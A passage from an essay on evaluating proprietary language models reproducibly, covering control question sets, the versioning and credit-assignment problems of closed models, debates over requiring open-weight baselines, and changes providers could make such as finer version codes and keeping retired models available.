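A small set of control questions, repeated before and after the run and then every month or so, can catch the larger changes in an endpoint. For the example evaluation priced earlier, the control set could be 50 of the 1,000 questions, each answered ten times. Those 500 answers would cost about $6 per session at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. At 80% accuracy, chance alone can move the score by up to about 5 points between sessions. Cheap tests based on a single token can detect much smaller changes, but they need logprobs or a temperature setting, so the control set is more practical for many of the newest proprietary models.

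*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests grouping such questions by what could go wrong and setting a pass mark for each group, so that an improvement in one can't hide a failure in another. Its example for a coding assistant requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to have the right format, and no security violations. A pass mark of 100% will cause many false alarms. If a model formats 99% of its answers correctly, a set of 50 answers will contain at least one formatting mistake about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even when the model hasn't changed.

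Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change to the model. With so few runs, ordinary variation between answers could explain the difference just as well. They acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

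Finally, evaluators should run the old model and its successor side by side before the old one is retired. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Until the retirement date, evaluators can test both on the same questions. Suppose Opus 4.5 scores 70% and Opus 5.5 scores 78%. If another team later gets 78% from Opus 5.5, its test setup probably matches the original. If it gets 70%, something in its setup or in the endpoint is different, and the team should look for the cause before questioning the old result. Evaluators will have to repeat the comparison with a new successor when Opus 5.5 is due for retirement, and each comparison adds sampling error.

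### What researchers can learn from a closed model

Good records show what an evaluator tested, but not whether a proprietary model was suitable to test. Michaelov and colleagues have made the most systematic case against testing proprietary models. They define a "closed model" as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, and they describe three problems with drawing scientific conclusions from one.

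The versioning problem is that a result applies only to the runs that produced it, since the provider can change or withdraw the model behind the name. The credit assignment problem is that nobody outside the provider can tell whether a result comes from the model or from another part of the system. For example, a system with a calculator attached does better at arithmetic than its language model alone.

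The information restriction problem is that many tests need more than the text a model generates. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something else. To test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, a researcher can check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the next word. The model's continuation may contain neither word. Asking the model which word fits better also tests its skill at answering questions, which tends to favor larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

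Their conclusions depend on what the researcher wants to show:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only after solving the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only after solving versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
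| Explain a model's behavior from its outputs | Only after solving all three problems | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's inner workings | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

A host can change what it serves under a model's name, as Together AI did with a Mistral model, so two of these judgments look too firm. One is Michaelov and colleagues' claim that services hosting open-weight models solve the versioning problem. The other is the "yes" for performance measurement, which is justified only if evaluators run the weights themselves or check the hosted model against a trusted copy.

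The table also sets a rather strict standard for comparing proprietary models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that offers exact versions, lasting access and proof that the version is unchanged. But OpenAI and Anthropic promise fixed snapshots, usually for a year or more, which is often enough to compare two of them in the same week. Such a comparison covers whole products, including filters and hidden prompts, and can't show why one did better. Michaelov and colleagues accept these comparisons in principle, and a hospital choosing between two products needs one.

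Safety tests of a proprietary model can give firmer evidence that it is dangerous than that it is safe. If the model completes a cyberattack exercise once, that proves the system could do it, and no later update can make the result false. Showing that the model can't do it is much harder. If it fails 300 independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate was below about 1%, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But this result covers only the prompts, scaffold and endpoint tested, at the time of the test. A better scaffold or a change to the serving stack could allow the model to succeed.

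### How strict the rules should be

Researchers who worry about closed models disagree about what to do. In 2023 the computational linguist Anna Rogers proposed that nobody should have to compare their work with a model that isn't "open and reasonably reproducible" (quoted in Willison 2023, *3rd April 2023*). Under her rule, reviewers could not demand a comparison with GPT-4, but authors could still include one. According to Michaelov and colleagues, ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major language processing conferences, now tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

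Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, argue that researchers who choose a proprietary model should justify the choice. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, want psychologists to prioritize open models and standardize how they report their methods. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, goes further and calls for strictly open models wherever possible. He cites OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, which nearly a hundred papers had used, but leaves "some limited role" for research on proprietary models.

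The sharpest disagreement is about when to reject a paper. Michaelov and colleagues consider rejection valid if the authors don't justify using a closed model and limit their claims accordingly. Baltes and colleagues think missing version details usually call for a minor revision, and rarely warrant rejection unless the gaps hide deeper flaws.

These proposals also come from overlapping groups. Alexis Palmer co-wrote two of them, and Spirling and McLoughlin both worked on the behavioral science checklist. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement among the same number of independent papers would be.

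### The case for testing proprietary models

The strongest reason to test proprietary models is that people use them. Studying an open-weight model can't establish whether ChatGPT gives users dangerous medical advice, even if the open model may be easier to study. Michaelov and colleagues accept this and recommend studying deployed systems when the question is how AI affects people. They note that even a single proven case of harmful behavior can matter immediately.

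Proprietary models are also often the most capable, so they may be the first to have a dangerous ability. If evaluators tested only open-weight models, governments would depend on the companies' own tests for some of the largest risks. Michaelov and colleagues reply that nobody should accept a claim of superior performance without evidence that the researchers dealt with the three problems. That standard is fair for a research paper, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model next month can't wait for ideal conditions, so it is better off with an imperfect outside test than with none.

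Results that nobody can reproduce after a model is retired can still be useful. A score from March 2026 can inform a decision in April even if the provider shuts the model down in December.

*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* argues that the difficulty isn't new. Many economists already rely on proprietary software, and they use online services mainly to collect or encode data, which they can save. Suppose a model labels 10,000 news articles as optimistic or pessimistic, and an economist compares the labels with share prices. If the economist publishes the labels, readers can repeat the statistical analysis and check a few hundred labels by hand without access to the model. Saved outputs help much less if the model itself is the subject of the study. The comparison with proprietary software is also imperfect, because an installed program usually keeps working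 after its maker releases a new version.

Hosted access is much cheaper than buying a server, but that saving isn't a reason to choose a proprietary model, because hosts sell access to open-weight models too, often at low prices. Michaelov and colleagues also point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European service, which let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free.

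Habit and convenience probably explain some choices of model, such as the heavy use of OpenAI's models in the software engineering papers that Angermeir and colleagues reviewed.

### What an open baseline adds

As a compromise, Baltes and colleagues propose that researchers who test a proprietary model should also run at least one open-weight model on the same task, and publish enough for others to repeat the open-weight part. They exempt studies in which the language model is a side issue, and those where adding an open-weight model would be impractical, such as experiments in which human participants would have to do every task with two models.

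The baseline mainly checks the test itself. Suppose a study reports 80% for a proprietary model and 65% for a downloaded baseline. Two years later the proprietary model is gone, but a second team also gets 65% from the downloaded model. The questions, prompts and scoring program evidently still work as they did, which makes the 80% more believable but doesn't confirm it. If the second team gets 50%, something in the setup has probably changed or was never described properly, so the 80% is also in doubt.

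A baseline can also help to identify why a score changed. If the proprietary model's score falls by 8 points between two sessions while a local model's score stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the endpoint than the test script. This inference can fail when a scoring rule affects only one of the models, as with the formatting marks in GPT-4's code in June 2023. A local model that never added them would have kept its score, and the evaluator might have concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at coding.

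Baltes and colleagues also want researchers to report how often the models agree, which is easy to misread. Suppose two models each label 90% of code samples as safe. If they labeled at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the samples. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is only slightly better than chance. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because models can share biases.

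An open baseline doesn't measure the risks of the proprietary model. Even two DeepSeek models of the same generation differed widely on one security benchmark, and models from different companies can differ at least as much. The baseline keeps part of a study reproducible, but readers still depend on the provider to reproduce the rest.

### What providers could change

The easiest improvement would be for providers to record changes in more detail, by attaching separate codes to each response for the weights, the hidden system prompt, the filters and the serving software. OpenAI's fingerprint covered the whole backend with one code, so users couldn't tell a routine software update from a more important change. Separate codes wouldn't reveal what the parts contain. They would take some engineering work, and a provider might worry that a new filter code would prompt attackers to look for gaps.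 Attackers can already test the filters directly, so the extra risk seems small.

Logprobs are more sensitive because they reveal more than the text does, and a competitor could use them to train a copy of the model. The model already calculates them, so returning them takes little extra computation. A provider could return only the logprobs of a single token for a few fixed prompts, processed on the same servers as ordinary requests. These would be enough for cheap tests of whether the model has changed, but almost useless for copying it. They wouldn't help with the "leaves" and "water" test, in which researchers choose the words whose probabilities they need. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered probabilities for chosen words since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, so providers would probably have to restrict them to approved researchers.

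Keeping models available for longer costs more, but Anthropic has made one exception to its retirements. It still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying users of its website and through its API by request, and says it intends to grant API access liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of it, and has not committed to doing the same for other models.

Anthropic's point that costs grow with the number of models it serves assumes that every model is always available, but researchers could manage with occasional access. If a retired model fits on a server with eight B300 processors, keeping it online costs about $650,000 a year at the median rental price of $74.56 an hour. Thirteen such models could share one server, each loaded for one week per quarter, at about $50,000 per model per year. Researchers would sometimes wait three months for a run, which is acceptable for checking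 a published result. The provider would also have to maintain old software and filters, so the real cost would be higher.

OpenAI's reasons for retiring models don't rule out keeping them available to researchers. In an email copied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, the company said a round of shutdowns in 2026 was meant "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". A service for researchers, separate from the ordinary list of models, would hardly affect either goal.

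Providers could go further and release the weights of retired models, which would let anyone keep a copy, but the company would permanently lose control of the model. Competitors could study the design, and anyone could remove the safety training, which matters most for the models with the most dangerous abilities. Lending the weights to a few universities would be less drastic, but each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal them from. The provider could instead run the old model on its own servers and let researchers send in questions, so that no copy has to leave the company. Researchers would have to trust that the provider had loaded the right weights, though they could partly check this by comparing new answers with ones they had saved before the model was retired.
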